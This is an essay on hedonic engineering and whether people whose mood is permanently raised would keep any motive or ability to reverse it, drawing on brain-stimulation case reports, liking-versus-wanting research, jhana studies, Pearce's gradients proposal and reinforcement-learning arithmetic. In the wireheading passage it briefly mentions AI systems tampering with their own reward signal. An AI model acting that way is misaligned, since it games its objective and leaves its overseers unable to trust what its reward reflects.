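# Redesigning How We Feel So That No One Wants to Change It Back

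## What does it mean to leave no motive for going back?

Hedonic engineering is the deliberate alteration of a person's capacity for happiness and suffering. Doctors already practise modest versions of it with antidepressants, and surgeons are testing brain implants for depression that no other treatment relieves. Stronger versions are still hypothetical, such as gene editing that would make children naturally cheerful, or implants that would keep a healthy person's mood far above its natural level. Most of the debate about them is over whether such a life would be good. A narrower problem is that people often discover a decision was a mistake because they feel bad about the result, and hedonic engineering alters that feeling.

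Suppose a surgeon gives Joan, who is forty, healthy and rather low-spirited, an implant that lifts her mood for good. It comes with a working off switch, which she keeps in a kitchen drawer. Nobody has forbidden her to use it, but in ten years she has never thought of doing so.

Nobody can tell from the unpressed switch in the drawer alone whether Joan has lost her way back. She may think the matter over every New Year and decide to stay as she is, or it may just as easily be that the question can no longer occur to her.

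### Four ways a return can close

Sometimes the obstacle to going back is purely technical. Suppose the surgeon had destroyed a small piece of Joan's brain tissue instead of implanting a device, as surgeons still do for some severe psychiatric illnesses, and she came to hate the result. She would have a motive and a good reason to go back, and she would be thinking clearly, but she would have no way to do it.

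The bioethicist Jonathan Pugh (2019), in *No going back?*, compares such surgery with deep brain stimulation, in which an implanted electrode delivers current for as long as it stays on. He distinguishes a temporary change from one that the patient controls. A common cold is temporary, but nobody can decide when it ends. Pugh says "full-blooded" reversibility requires some control over when the old state returns. Joan's switch gives her that control, at least at first. Pugh also discusses a study by Diana Ruge and colleagues of people who had received stimulation for movement disorders for more than four and a half years. Some of the benefit persisted after the current stopped, possibly because the brain had reorganised itself. This does not much trouble Pugh, because patients have years to get used to the treatment or stop it. But he assumes that patients keep asking themselves whether to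 stop. Joan does not, so her switch could lose some of its power to restore her old state without her ever finding out.

A person can lose the motive for going back while everything else stays in place. A motive is a state that actually moves someone to act. Suppose the manufacturer writes to Joan that her implant is slowly damaging her hearing. She agrees that this is a reason to switch it off, but she puts the letter in the drawer with the switch and never gets round to switching the implant off. She would go willingly if her sister drove her to the clinic. Joan used to act because of a dissatisfaction signal, meaning any state, felt or unfelt, that registers something as wrong and moves a person to act. The implant has quietened that signal.

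A reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act, whether or not it motivates anyone. Joan could have no reason to press the switch and still want to. Suppose the implant has done her no harm and her life has improved by every standard she or anyone else would apply. She then comes to believe, out of superstition, that so much good luck must bring misfortune, and she reaches for the switch. She has the means and the motive, and she can think the question through, but she has no reason to press it. Philosophers disagree about how often that description would be true, and in particular about whether a wholly contented person can have a reason that nothing in her feelings reflects.

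Finally, Joan may have lost the ability to reconsider, which requires imagining the alternative, comparing it fairly with her present state, and acting on the result. She could lose any one of these abilities without losing the others.

- Imagination fails in a future that HedWeb's *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering* attributes to some futurists, where suffering has become "physiologically inconceivable" and people can no more picture it than we can picture being a bat.
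- Comparison fails in euphoric mania. The philosopher David Pearce (1995), in *The Hedonistic Imperative*, likens the manic person to someone who has arrived in Heaven and then hears that there has been a mistake. Everything feels so right that the suggestion is not credible.
- Action fails in severe addiction, where the urge to take a drug can defeat a sincere wish to quit.

A person can lose this capacity without losing anything else. A manic Joan might flick the switch for fun, and her family might have excellent reasons for her to do so, but she would still be unable to weigh those reasons. Turning the device off can sometimes restore the capacity, as it did for a patient with Parkinson's disease whose case Pugh takes from Leentjens and colleagues. With the current on, the man could move tolerably well but was manic and not competent to decide about his treatment. With it off, he could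 think clearly but was so disabled that he would have to live in a nursing home. He made his decision with the current off, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric ward. An off switch can restore judgement in this way only if somebody uses it.

### Feeling, baseline and pull

Hedonic tone is how good or bad an experience feels. Hedonic zero is the point where an experience feels neither good nor bad. A toothache is below hedonic zero, and a warm bath is above it.

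The hedonic set point is the level of wellbeing to which a person tends to return after good or bad events. According to *Reflections on changeability versus stability of health-related quality of life*, the psychologists Brickman and Campbell argued in 1971 that people adapt to new circumstances much as the nose adapts to a perfume, and return to "hedonic neutrality", or zero. Diener and colleagues later revised this theory because most people are happy most of the time, which puts their set point above zero.

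People do not always return to their set point, which can move without surgery. *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?* quotes Diener's group, which found that people adapted fully to marriage but not to unemployment or severe disability, even after many years. Findings on marriage differ, though. *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* cites work in which marriage also had lasting effects.

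Gómez-Emilsson (2016), in *Wireheading Done Right*, an essay for the Qualia Research Institute, describes a model of this pull by Oravecz, Tuerlinckx and Vandekerckhove. Their version also tracks how energetic a person feels and lets the baseline shift with the hour of the day. Stripped down to hedonic tone, it is a random walk on a leash:

*dx = θ(μ − x) dt + σ dW*

Here *x* is hedonic tone at a given moment, *μ* is the set point, *θ* is the strength of the pull towards *μ*, and the last term represents random daily events, with *σ* setting the size of their effect. Any lift above *μ* shrinks on average by the same fraction each day. If *θ* is 0.1 per day, half of the lift is gone within a week. One large dose of happiness would therefore not last, so Joan's implant has to keep pushing *x* upwards or raise *μ*. If it only pushes *x* upwards, Joan will slide back to her old level after she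 turns it off, at the speed set by *θ*. If ten years of use have moved *μ* itself, turning it off may change little.

The last pair of terms, liking and wanting, concerns what hedonic tone leaves out. Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the pull to seek it. People usually treat them as the same thing, and for a long time neuroscientists did too, because the chemical messenger dopamine was thought to produce both. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes how researchers separated the two in the laboratory. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do, so experimenters can measure liking without making the animal work for a reward. After researchers destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the parts of rats' brains that drive reward-seeking, the rats never again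 ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. But when an experimenter put a sweet solution into their mouths, they still showed the normal signs of enjoying it.

The opposite separation occurs in people. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge recount, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of the drug and another for salt water. The dose was too weak to produce any pleasure or measurable effect on the heart. The users insisted that both buttons were worthless and that they were trying them equally, but they kept pressing the one for cocaine.

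Joan's failure to reach for the switch is not good evidence that she likes her life, because weakened motivation would produce the same behaviour. Reaching for a button that kept the implant running would not settle whether she likes her life either.

### Three designs

Proposals for redesigning mood fall into three groups, and they remove different things.

Constant bliss keeps a person feeling maximally good whatever happens, so no event feels better or worse than any other.

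With gradients of wellbeing, people's feelings still rise and fall with events but never drop below hedonic zero, so what would have been a bad day is just a less good one. This design removes everything that feels bad in itself but keeps the differences between more and less good feelings.

Suppressing negative emotions leaves pleasures roughly as they were. A person altered this way would not be afraid, ashamed or sad, but she need not be especially happy.

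On an invented scale of hedonic tone from −10 to +10, constant bliss moves every event to +10. Gradients make each new value 7 plus 0.3 times the old one, which compresses the range to between 4 and 10. Suppression replaces every negative value with zero.

| Event in Joan's life | Before | Constant bliss | Gradients | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her brother dies | −9 | 10 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Burglars empty the house | −6 | 10 | 5.2 | 0 |
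| A dull Tuesday | 1 | 10 | 7.3 | 1 |
| Her birthday | 5 | 10 | 8.5 | 5 |

Under gradients the four events keep their order but move closer together. Under suppression the dull Tuesday and the birthday stay as far apart as before, while the death and the burglary become indistinguishable in tone. These numbers leave out much of what emotions do. Fear and anger each prepare a person for a particular kind of response, and HedWeb grants that each of the core emotions carried its own sort of information for our ancestors.

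No one yet knows how to remove the lows without affecting the highs. Gómez-Emilsson holds that SSRIs, a common class of antidepressants, soften the low that follows a high but blunt the highs as well. The Dalai Lama has set a condition that would, more or less, preserve the capacity to reconsider such a change. HedWeb quotes him as telling a neuroscience congress in 2005 that he would be the first patient if a riskless electrode could free him of negative emotions "without impairing intelligence and the critical mind".

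### From soma to gradients

The best-known ancestor of these designs is soma, the drug in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932). Citizens of the World State take it to escape reality for a while and return without a headache. Mustapha Mond, one of the Controllers who govern the state, says that once the drug existed, "Stability was practically assured". Soma is weaker than Joan's implant because it wears off, leaving citizens with an unaltered mind after each dose. When sober, they accept this arrangement largely because the state has conditioned them from infancy, partly through lessons in their sleep.

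Two decades later, in the 1950s, James Olds and his colleagues implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the animals deliver the current themselves by pressing a lever. According to HedWeb, rats pressed it up to 10,000 times an hour to stimulate the most rewarding sites, and a rat would cross an electrified grid to reach the lever. In *Death by Ecstasy*, a 1969 novella by the science fiction writer Larry Niven, a man is found dead in a locked apartment with a transformer plugged into his skull, having apparently starved while he stimulated his own pleasure centre. Niven called such people wireheads, and wireheading has since come to mean producing reward directly, by electrode or similar means, instead of through the things that normally bring it. Writers on artificial intelligence also use the word for a system that tampers with its own reward signal.

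Pearce wrote *The Hedonistic Imperative* partly to get away from both images. The manifesto calls for using genetic engineering and nanotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. Pearce considers wireheading a legitimate choice, but complains that people take it to represent all the options because it is the easiest to picture. He proposed raising the set point genetically while keeping the ups and downs. The EA Forum's *David Pearce* entry gives his later formula for this, "information-sensitive gradients of intelligent bliss", as opposed to "indiscriminate maxed-out bliss". Pearce claims that gradients would be enough to keep people motivated, because behaviour is guided by sensitivity to changes for better or worse, wherever on the scale they occur.

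He also applies the worry about imagination in the other direction. He suggests that people alive today may be living in a malaise that they are physiologically unable to recognise, because they have nothing to compare it with. If so, Joan had trouble comparing the two lives fairly before her operation as well as after it.

Two decades later, Gómez-Emilsson made the ability to leave a state part of the design. His list of desirable traits for a redesigned mind begins with always staying above hedonic zero, and it includes the power to leave any state that tends to hold a person in place. He imagines a daily cycle of energetic, spiritual and restful euphoria in which each makes the next easier to reach, so nobody feels compelled to stay in one for long. In this scheme, people leave one kind of euphoria only for another, and the list does not include a way to return to the mind they had before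 the change.

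## What do brain stimulation cases show?

Nobody has lived for ten years with an implant like Joan's. The closest evidence comes from laboratory rats and a few patients who received electrodes for pain, depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder or Parkinson's disease. Some of them could not stop stimulating themselves. Others liked how the current made them feel and asked their doctors for more. One man lost his judgement. Joan is most like the patients who were content, whom researchers know least about.

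### Compulsion

James Olds and Peter Milner discovered self-stimulation by accident in Montreal. According to Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, Olds had little experience of brain surgery and placed the electrode in his first rat well forward of the midbrain region he was aiming for. He let the rat roam a table top and switched the current on from time to time. If he did this while the rat was in a particular corner, it tended to go back there, and when he picked a new spot, the rat's preference moved too. The rat died before the two men had finished testing it, and they never recovered its brain. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, an X-ray suggested that the electrode tip lay in or near the septal area, in the forebrain. Milner then built a box in which rats pressed to receive the current, and the pair's 1954 paper reports the results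 from a larger group of animals tested in it.

Olds and Milner had measured how readily a rat would work for the current. Psychologists at the time equated reinforcement, meaning anything that makes an animal repeat an act, with reward, and reward with pleasure, so the public heard that Olds had found the brain's pleasure centre. This reading had a little independent support. In 1936 Erna and Frederic Gibbs had reported stimulating more than 400 sites in the brains of awake cats, three of which made the cats purr. All three were in the rear of the lateral hypothalamus, where Olds later found that rats stimulated themselves fastest. However, purring in cats is weak evidence about what rats feel.

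In *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) deprived rats of food, then offered them brain stimulation as well as a bar that delivered food. The rats chose the stimulation. According to *Dopamine and Beyond*, rats will pursue stimulation of the main reward pathway in preference to both food and water, and they work harder for it if they have just had some. A starving rat that ignores food may be as hungry as ever, even though hunger no longer determines what it does.

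The psychiatrist Robert Heath used the method on human patients. According to Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), he reported two cases in the early 1960s, and in 1972 he implanted electrodes in a 24-year-old gay man identified in the literature only as B-19. The man had been hospitalized repeatedly for suicidal depression and had temporal lobe epilepsy. He consented to the electrodes, which Heath implanted for other reasons before testing whether pleasurable stimulation would encourage him to have sex with a female prostitute. It did, and the study is now notorious in the history of attempts to "convert" gay people. Nobody can say how much of the result came from the current, because B-19 was very ill and his doctor plainly wanted a particular result. The case does show that the person who controls the current may be able to use it for an aim the patient never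 had.

The most detailed human case of compulsion arose by accident from a treatment for pain. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus, which relays sensation. Chemical Mind's *The Erotic Button* reports that she had a slipped disc and years of severe pain that drugs and surgery had failed to relieve. An earlier electrode had helped for six months, and the new one also worked for a few months. By then she had discovered that certain settings produced erotic sensations, and when the pain came back she kept using the device for them.

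She kept the stimulator at 75 per cent of its maximum and added short bursts at full power. This aroused her but never brought her to orgasm. According to passages from the report quoted by Mind Hacks, at the worst times she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and stopped washing. She tampered with the device to get more current, and the fingertip she used on the dial developed a chronic ulcer. This went on for two years, during which she also had anxiety attacks, drank water compulsively and did almost nothing else.

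Portenoy and colleagues found that while the current was on, the left side of her body weakened and lost sensation, her verbal ability fell, and her stress hormones rose. Her brain also used more glucose, which made up for a shortfall on the right side. Some of her losses remained when the current was off. According to Chemical Mind, her IQ was 99 both before and after the implantation and had fallen by 11 points about three years later, while her memory score dropped from about 96 to 64. It is hard to attribute all of these declines to the electrode, since she was in chronic pain, took methadone and had a history of alcohol abuse.

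At times she begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, but after a short break she would demand it back. So she could see what was happening to her, had good reasons to stop, and partly wanted to, and failed only to follow through. This makes her almost the opposite of Joan. Her dissatisfaction signal worked well enough for her to ask for help, and her family knew something was wrong because she told them.

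Portenoy and colleagues concluded that the case establishes a potential for addiction to deep brain stimulation. One patient is enough to show that such addiction can happen. In a milder case from 2005, which Mind Hacks also mentions, a man with Parkinson's disease found that switching his device on and off gave him a "morphine like" sensation, and he became fond of doing it. If the pleasure came from the switching, leaving the current on might not have produced it.

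### Why pressing a button is weak evidence of pleasure

The New York woman's doctors called her response to the stimulation pleasurable, but according to Chemical Mind, she described it as "pleasant discomfort". Asked about the case for that account, Kent Berridge, the neuroscientist whose work with Terry Robinson separated liking from wanting, replied that nobody would sign up for such an electrode based on her description. He said there was a "massive explanatory gap" between the experience and her desire to repeat it.

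In Berridge's experiments, removing dopamine stopped rats from seeking food that they still enjoyed. According to *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, rats with raised dopamine run more eagerly towards sweet rewards, eat more and work harder for food, but their facial reactions do not reliably change.

Studies of human volunteers give similar results. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, giving ordinary people L-DOPA, a medicine that sharply raises dopamine, does not raise their ratings of pleasure. When people take amphetamine, the size of the dopamine surge poorly predicts how much they say they like the drug, but it better predicts how much more of it they want.

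Researchers can increase liking too, but they have to be more precise. According to *The Role of Mu-Opioids for Reward and Threat Processing in Humans*, rats show more enjoyment of food after researchers inject opioid-like drugs into small "hotspots" in their brains. Berridge and Robinson, in a passage quoted in *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice*, describe the systems behind wanting as "large and robust" and those behind liking as "smaller and fragile". If they are right, it is probably easier to build an implant that people use compulsively than one they enjoy.

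Chemical Mind describes an experiment by David Nguyen and Berridge. A rat that gets a shock from touching an electrified rod will normally bury the rod in bedding. Nguyen and Berridge modified rats so that light could activate their reward-seeking circuits. Once a rat had been shocked, they switched the light on whenever it came within two centimetres of the rod. The rats touched the rod again, flinched, and touched it again. Some nibbled it while it was shocking them. They preferred the rod to a lever that gave them the same stimulation with no shock. When the experimenters turned the light off for good, the rats buried the rod.

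Chemical Mind goes further than the evidence in concluding that the woman cannot have been feeling any pleasure. Her doctors recorded a pleasurable response, and she herself used the word "pleasant". Berridge's results support only the conclusion that her use of the dial cannot settle whether she felt pleasure.

If the manufacturer tested Joan's implant by letting volunteers choose whether to keep it running, and 98 per cent did, the company would probably advertise this as a satisfaction rate. But an implant that acted only on wanting, and not on enjoyment, could produce the same figure.

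### Contentment

A 33-year-old German man came closer than any of these patients to choosing his own mood. Surgeons had placed electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and an anxiety disorder, and the treatment had worked fairly well. According to Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, he went to a hospital in Tübingen when his battery needed changing, and the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried a range of voltages with him. At each one, the man rated his wellbeing and his anxiety from 1 to 10. Synofzik and two colleagues published the case in 2012.

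| Setting | Wellbeing | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 3 volts | roughly normal | roughly normal |
| 4 volts | 10 | none |
| 5 volts | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They settled on 3 volts. The next day, before going home, the man said he felt fine but would like to be a "little happier" in the weeks ahead, and asked Synofzik to turn up the voltage. Synofzik refused, explaining that it might be unhealthy to live in permanent rapture and that a person should leave room for natural swings of mood. The patient gave in and went home. He eventually stopped coming to his check-ups, and his doctors lost track of him.

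The ratings come from one man in one session. He and Synofzik started at the lowest voltage and increased it in steps, so he may have expected each step to feel better than the last. He also spent only a short time at 4 volts, so nobody knows whether he would still have rated himself at 10 after a month, or would have wanted a higher voltage by then.

The patient asked to go up while he was at 3 volts, in a roughly normal mood, with a fresh memory of how 4 volts had felt. He could therefore compare the two settings rather well, at least for short exposures. Someone who takes this as a warning about Joan has to assume that he would have lost interest in coming down once he lived at 4 volts. The case can't show that, because Synofzik never let him try. At 5 volts his anxiety shot back up and he said it was too much, so he still had a signal to stop at that setting. Anyone designing a smoother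 euphoria would presumably regard that anxiety as a side effect and try to remove it.

Specialists disagree about whether patients like him will always ask for more. Helen Mayberg, a pioneer of deep brain stimulation for depression, told Nautilus that anyone who stimulates the reward system ends up with people who demand more and more current. She stimulates a different area and describes her treatment as lifting patients from minus 10 to 0. Thomas Schläpfer, who treats depression by stimulating a reward pathway, replied that he and his colleagues have never seen even mild mania in those patients. He said the worst reaction to too much current was a tingling like the effect of too much coffee. Each is speaking from their own field of practice, and the answer may well depend on where the electrode goes.

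The case closest to Joan's is also the least documented. Schermer (2011), in *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement*, takes it from a newspaper interview with the Dutch psychiatrist Damiaan Denys, whose team had implanted electrodes in a young woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Her compulsions did not diminish, but at one setting she suddenly felt very happy. She asked Denys to leave the setting alone because she finally felt well. He told her that his job was "to rid you of your complaints, not to make you happy", and switched the device off.

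Before the operation, her compulsions troubled her enough that she accepted brain surgery. Afterwards, as far as anyone could tell, she had the same compulsions but minded them less. The current seems to have weakened the dissatisfaction signal without changing the compulsions themselves. Her illness still gave her a reason to look for a better stimulation setting, but she had lost much of her motivation to do so.

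That description is based on a few sentences in a newspaper. Denys gave no ratings of the woman's mood, and Schermer notes that her happiness might have been a symptom of mania or the lifting of a depression that accompanied the disorder. If a depression had lifted, she may have been seeing her situation more accurately than before. Schermer finds no obvious sign that the woman lacked the mental capacity to decide. She also predicts that once the woman knew that the current was causing her mood and that her compulsions remained, the woman would probably conclude that the stimulation had not really made her life more satisfying, though she might reasonably prefer it to being both disabled and miserable. One difficulty with this prediction is that the woman would be thinking in the mood that had made the compulsions tolerable.

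It would have helped to ask Joan again with the device off. When Mayberg's team first switched on an electrode in a patient with depression, the woman compared the feeling to seeing the first shoots after a long winter. She reported that it vanished as soon as they switched the current off. She could easily compare the two states because they were only moments apart, whereas Joan would have to compare her present mood with a ten-year-old memory.

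### Loss of judgement

The Parkinson's patient from the previous section did get to decide with the current turned down. *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), by Albert Leentjens and his colleagues, describes the case. The patient was 62, and three years after his operation the stimulation had made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser did not help. Turning the current down cleared his head but left him bedridden, and his doctors could find no setting that avoided both problems. *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert, 2017) adds that the range between too little and too much current had narrowed as his disease advanced.

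In that clear-headed state he chose mania and movement, and was legally committed at his own request to a long-stay psychiatric ward. He chose mania because the alternative was being unable to move and living in a nursing home, not because it felt good. If his doctors had found a setting that let him walk with a level mood, he would very likely have taken it. His choice is weak evidence of what a healthy person would do if only happiness were at stake. It does count against the common assumption that anyone who recovers clear judgement will want to keep it, since he gave his up for a reason most people can understand. Whether such a decision should bind him once he is manic is a question about rules for deciding in advance.

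His mania was also easy to notice, because it produced debts and chaos. A drug or implant that impaired a person's judgement but left her polite, solvent and punctual would give her family much less reason to call a doctor, even though she would need one. As Leentjens and colleagues point out, patients on medication can cut down or stop whenever they like, but patients with a brain stimulator largely depend on their doctor for its settings. Joan has her own switch, so she doesn't depend on a doctor in this way, but this also means that no doctor needs to see her and ask how she is.

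### Bliss without craving

Some meditators report that intense pleasure on demand need not end badly, though all of these cases might suggest that it must. Practised meditators say they can enter the jhanas at will. These are a series of eight states of deep concentration that Buddhists described more than two thousand years ago. The early ones bring great joy, and the later ones are calmer and more remote from the senses.

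In *Case Study of Ecstatic Meditation*, Hagerty, Isaacs and colleagues (2013) recorded one such meditator, a 53-year-old man with about 6,000 hours of practice. To their knowledge, he was the only person in the United States with the necessary training who was willing to take part. He moved through the states in order while lying in a brain scanner, signalling each change with his finger. He compared the first jhana to continuous multiple orgasms and the second to opening a birthday present and finding exactly what he had most wished for.

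The first jhana made the meditator's head move too much for scanning. In the second, activity in his nucleus accumbens rose clearly, but not extremely, above its resting level. Hagerty and colleagues suggest that even a modest reward signal feels enormous when most of the brain is quiet. Meditators also report that the jhanas take less effort to reach over time, whereas drug users need ever larger doses. No meditator has reported withdrawal after stopping.

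If all this is accurate, the woman with the thalamic electrode is not representative of everyone who can produce intense pleasure at will. But the scan cannot settle the most important question, whether the man's brain activity reflected wanting or liking. The chemical systems for the two lie so close together in the nucleus accumbens that an ordinary scanner cannot tell them apart. The readings also diverged from the man's reports. He described the third jhana as blissful too, but by then activity in his nucleus accumbens had fallen almost to its resting level. By the fifth it was lower still, which Hagerty and colleagues think may be a sign of short-term depletion.

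Yang, Potash and colleagues (2025) scanned 20 practitioners for *The neuroscience of highly stable, positive, and refined states of consciousness*, which they describe as the first group brain-imaging study of the jhanas. Compared with counting and memory tasks, the jhanas reduced the local coordination of activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, one of the areas where Hagerty's meditator had shown an increase. The two studies used different measures, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but the larger study does not confirm the earlier account of the reward system. It also examined the jhanas themselves, not whether people crave them afterwards.

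The claim that meditators do not crave jhana therefore depends mostly on what they say, which may be unreliable. People who found the states addictive or unpleasant may have given up long before a researcher could interview them. Those who remain have spent years in a tradition that prizes equanimity, which makes craving awkward to admit. They may also be wrong about themselves, as the cocaine users in the previous section were when they insisted they were pressing both buttons equally. Not all meditators make the claim, either. One practitioner in *The Spiral of Attention, Arousal, and Release* says of the state, "of course, you don't want to get out of it."

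Researchers could test the claim by measuring how often practitioners return to the states and what they give up to do so. Hagerty and colleagues see a risk that a technique could short-circuit people's desire for education or long-term goals, which would do harm even if nobody suffered withdrawal. Unlike the stimulation from Joan's implant, the jhanas take effort to reach, and meditators return afterwards to ordinary consciousness, where they can think about whether to go again.

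### From a few patients to a lasting change

Most of the human evidence on stimulation comes from five people who were ill before the stimulation, whereas Joan was healthy. The electrodes acted on a few small sites for at most a few years, and the results depended heavily on the exact position of the tip. A genetic change to the set point would instead act from birth, so the person would have no earlier mood to remember. Turning off the current restored one man's insight and ended the rats' attraction to the rod, but nothing similar is available to someone whose genes have been edited.

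So the cases are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it would. A person can pursue a reward that she barely enjoys. She can be happy about a life in which the original problem is still there, and she can lose her insight and get it back when somebody else changes the stimulator's settings. Anyone who claims that a carefully designed implant could never have these effects has to explain why it would be different. But the cases don't show that every such implant would have them, because they involve only a handful of patients and Schläpfer's experience is evidence against it.

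Publication bias also distorts the picture. Leentjens and colleagues warn that it is a serious danger when doctors rely on single case histories and small series, because striking results are the ones that get published. For Joan, the bias probably hides the most relevant cases. Each of the five patients came to notice because of an experiment, a request, or behaviour that alarmed other people. A patient who felt wonderful, paid her bills and never asked her doctor for anything would not have become a case report, even if she had entirely lost the ability to reconsider.

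Leentjens and colleagues mention a proposal for central registers of all patients who receive an electrode as an experimental treatment. Such a register would help with Joan's problem only if someone also called the patients who had stopped coming in, including those with no complaints.

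## Would gradients of wellbeing keep people motivated?

People who always feel well may lose the motivation to do things, including going to their own check-ups. David Pearce has spent thirty years answering this objection to making our species happier. He argues that people do not need to feel bad to act, as long as some things feel better than others.

He is probably right about that, within limits. Simple arithmetic shows what those limits are and why his answer does not help Joan with her switch.

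### Dips instead of pain

In an interview with Raal (2025) in *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, Pearce supposed that human feeling now runs from −10 to +10 and imagined genetically engineering it to run from +70 to +100. The worst hour of such a life would be far better than our best, yet the range would be wider, at 30 points instead of 20. Drops within it, which he calls "hedonic dips", would serve the purpose that pain serves now. Touching a hot stove might take someone from 90 down to 72, and she would pull her hand away because 72 is so much worse than 90. Even if people stayed motivated, losing real pain and fear may cause other harm.

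In a post on HedWeb (2026), Pearce compares this kind of life to lovemaking, which has peaks and dips but is pleasant throughout. He thinks our descendants may be unable to feel dissatisfied, though they might keep a "functional analogue" of dissatisfaction that provides the same signal without the unpleasantness. He writes that uniform wellbeing would end the signalling role of feeling altogether, perhaps by leaving that role to AI that feels nothing. He considers this more radical than his own proposal.

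He also doesn't want to abolish the hedonic treadmill, the pull of mood back to its set point. In HedWeb's *Social Media Unsorted Postings* (2025), he compares the set point to a thermostat and writes that the enemy of learning is "uniform and unvarying happiness", not happiness itself. In the random-walk model of mood, this means raising the set point *μ* without changing the pull towards it or the daily jolts.

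Pearce's best living evidence is a small number of hyperthymic people, who have naturally high set points. He cites Jo Cameron, a woman whose genetic mutations spare her pain and anxiety, and wants researchers to study people like her for any hidden pitfalls. Such people suggest that a very good mood and a busy life can go together. But their moods still fall within the present human range, and those who come forward may be the ones doing well. Pearce suspects that many others remain undiscovered because, like Cameron, they think their mood is normal.

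### Why a constant changes nothing

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies agents learning from reward, offers a precise version of Pearce's claim. The agent receives a reward at every step. The value of a situation is the sum of all the rewards the agent can expect from there on, with later ones counting for less. A discount factor, *γ*, sets how much less. If *γ* is 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90 per cent of its size, a reward two steps away for 81 per cent, and so on. A steady reward of *r* at every step is therefore worth

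*r + γr + γ²r + … = r / (1 − γ)*

which is ten times *r* when *γ* is 0.9.

Suppose the reward is Joan's hedonic tone and each step is a year. She can stay in a dull job that gives her 2 a year or move to an enjoyable one that gives her 5. Staying is worth 20 and moving is worth 50, a gain of 30. Now suppose her implant adds 20 to everything she feels. The jobs then give her 22 and 25 a year and are worth 220 and 250, so she still gains 30 by moving.

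Adding any constant *c* to every reward adds *c*/(1 − *γ*) to the value of every situation, whatever the agent does, so the best option is still the best. *A Differentiated Reward Method for Reinforcement Learning based Multi-Vehicle Cooperative Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) gives the formula. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) splits the value of a situation into an offset, which is the same in every state, and a remainder that preserves the differences between states. An added constant changes only the offset. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved a more general result about which extra rewards a designer can add to a problem without changing the best policy, even if the designer knows nothing about how the agent's world works. A constant bonus is one of the simplest of these rewards when the agent's life has no end.

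Stretching the scale doesn't weaken motivation either. Pearce's range of +70 to +100 amounts to multiplying today's feelings by 1.5 and adding 85, which makes the two jobs worth 880 and 925. The gap grows to 45, so Joan should be keener to move than before. Constant bliss would remove that motivation. If both jobs feel like 10, both are worth 100, and her feelings don't favour either.

### When a choice can end a life

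The proof assumes that the agent continues forever no matter what it does, but people die, and some of their choices affect how long they live.

Suppose a third job is as enjoyable as the second but kills one in nine of its workers each year. Joan already counts next year at 90 per cent because it lies in the future. She now has to multiply that by eight-ninths, her chance of surviving the year, which gives 80 per cent. If being dead counts as zero, the deadly job is worth 5/(1 − 0.8), or 25.

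| Job | Feeling per year | Risk of death per year | Value before | Value with 20 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 2 | none | 20 | 220 |
| Enjoyable | 5 | none | 50 | 250 |
| Enjoyable but deadly | 5 | 1 in 9 | 25 | 125 |

Before the implant, Joan would rather have a deadly job than a dull one. Afterwards she would much rather have the dull one. This is reasonable, because every year of her life now contains far more happiness and she has more to lose by dying. But some people still have to fight fires and test aircraft, and if everyone were like Joan, there might be too few volunteers.

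The same effect would make life worth living for people whose lives feel worse than nothing. Someone who expects −1 a year indefinitely faces a total of −10, which is worse than being dead, counted as zero. Adding 20 a year raises the total to 190. Most people would count this as a benefit of the design, perhaps the main one.

To leave Joan's attitude to danger unchanged, the designers would have to give her a lump sum of 200 units of wellbeing at the moment of death, to make up for all the bonuses she would miss. Pearce said in 2025 that a higher set point does not oblige anyone to change their values, relationships or preferences. That may well be true of what Joan cares about, but she will make some different choices because she now has more to lose by dying.

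### Feelings too close to tell apart

So far Joan has had no trouble telling 22 from 25. She might have trouble if engineers could raise her lowest feelings but not her highest. Suppose they squeeze the old range of −10 to +10 into +8 to +10. Everything now feels good, and events keep their ranking. But the dull job gives 9.2 a year and the enjoyable one 9.5, so a difference of 3 has shrunk to 0.3. If Joan cannot notice differences smaller than 0.5, the two jobs feel the same to her. She would notice only differences that used to be 5 points or more.

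The economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker built a theory of happiness around this kind of limit. *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007) treats happiness as a measuring instrument that evolution gave people for ranking their options. The 2005 draft of the paper uses the example of a hunter-gatherer looking for fruit. Her choice of where to go and luck determine how much she brings home, and that amount determines how happy she is. Her brain is finite, so her happiness has a maximum and a minimum. She also cannot rank two routes if the happiness she expects from them differs by less than a small threshold.

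Rayo and Becker note that without that threshold, she would make the same choice under any scale of happiness that never falls as the amount of fruit increases and is not completely flat. This is Pearce's claim, reached by a different argument. Constant bliss is excluded because it is a completely flat scale.

Given the threshold, the best scale under the model's assumptions is a single step. The forager feels as good as she can if she brings home at least what the best choice would yield on average, and as bad as she can if she falls short. This puts all the available contrast at the point that separates a good choice from a slightly worse one.

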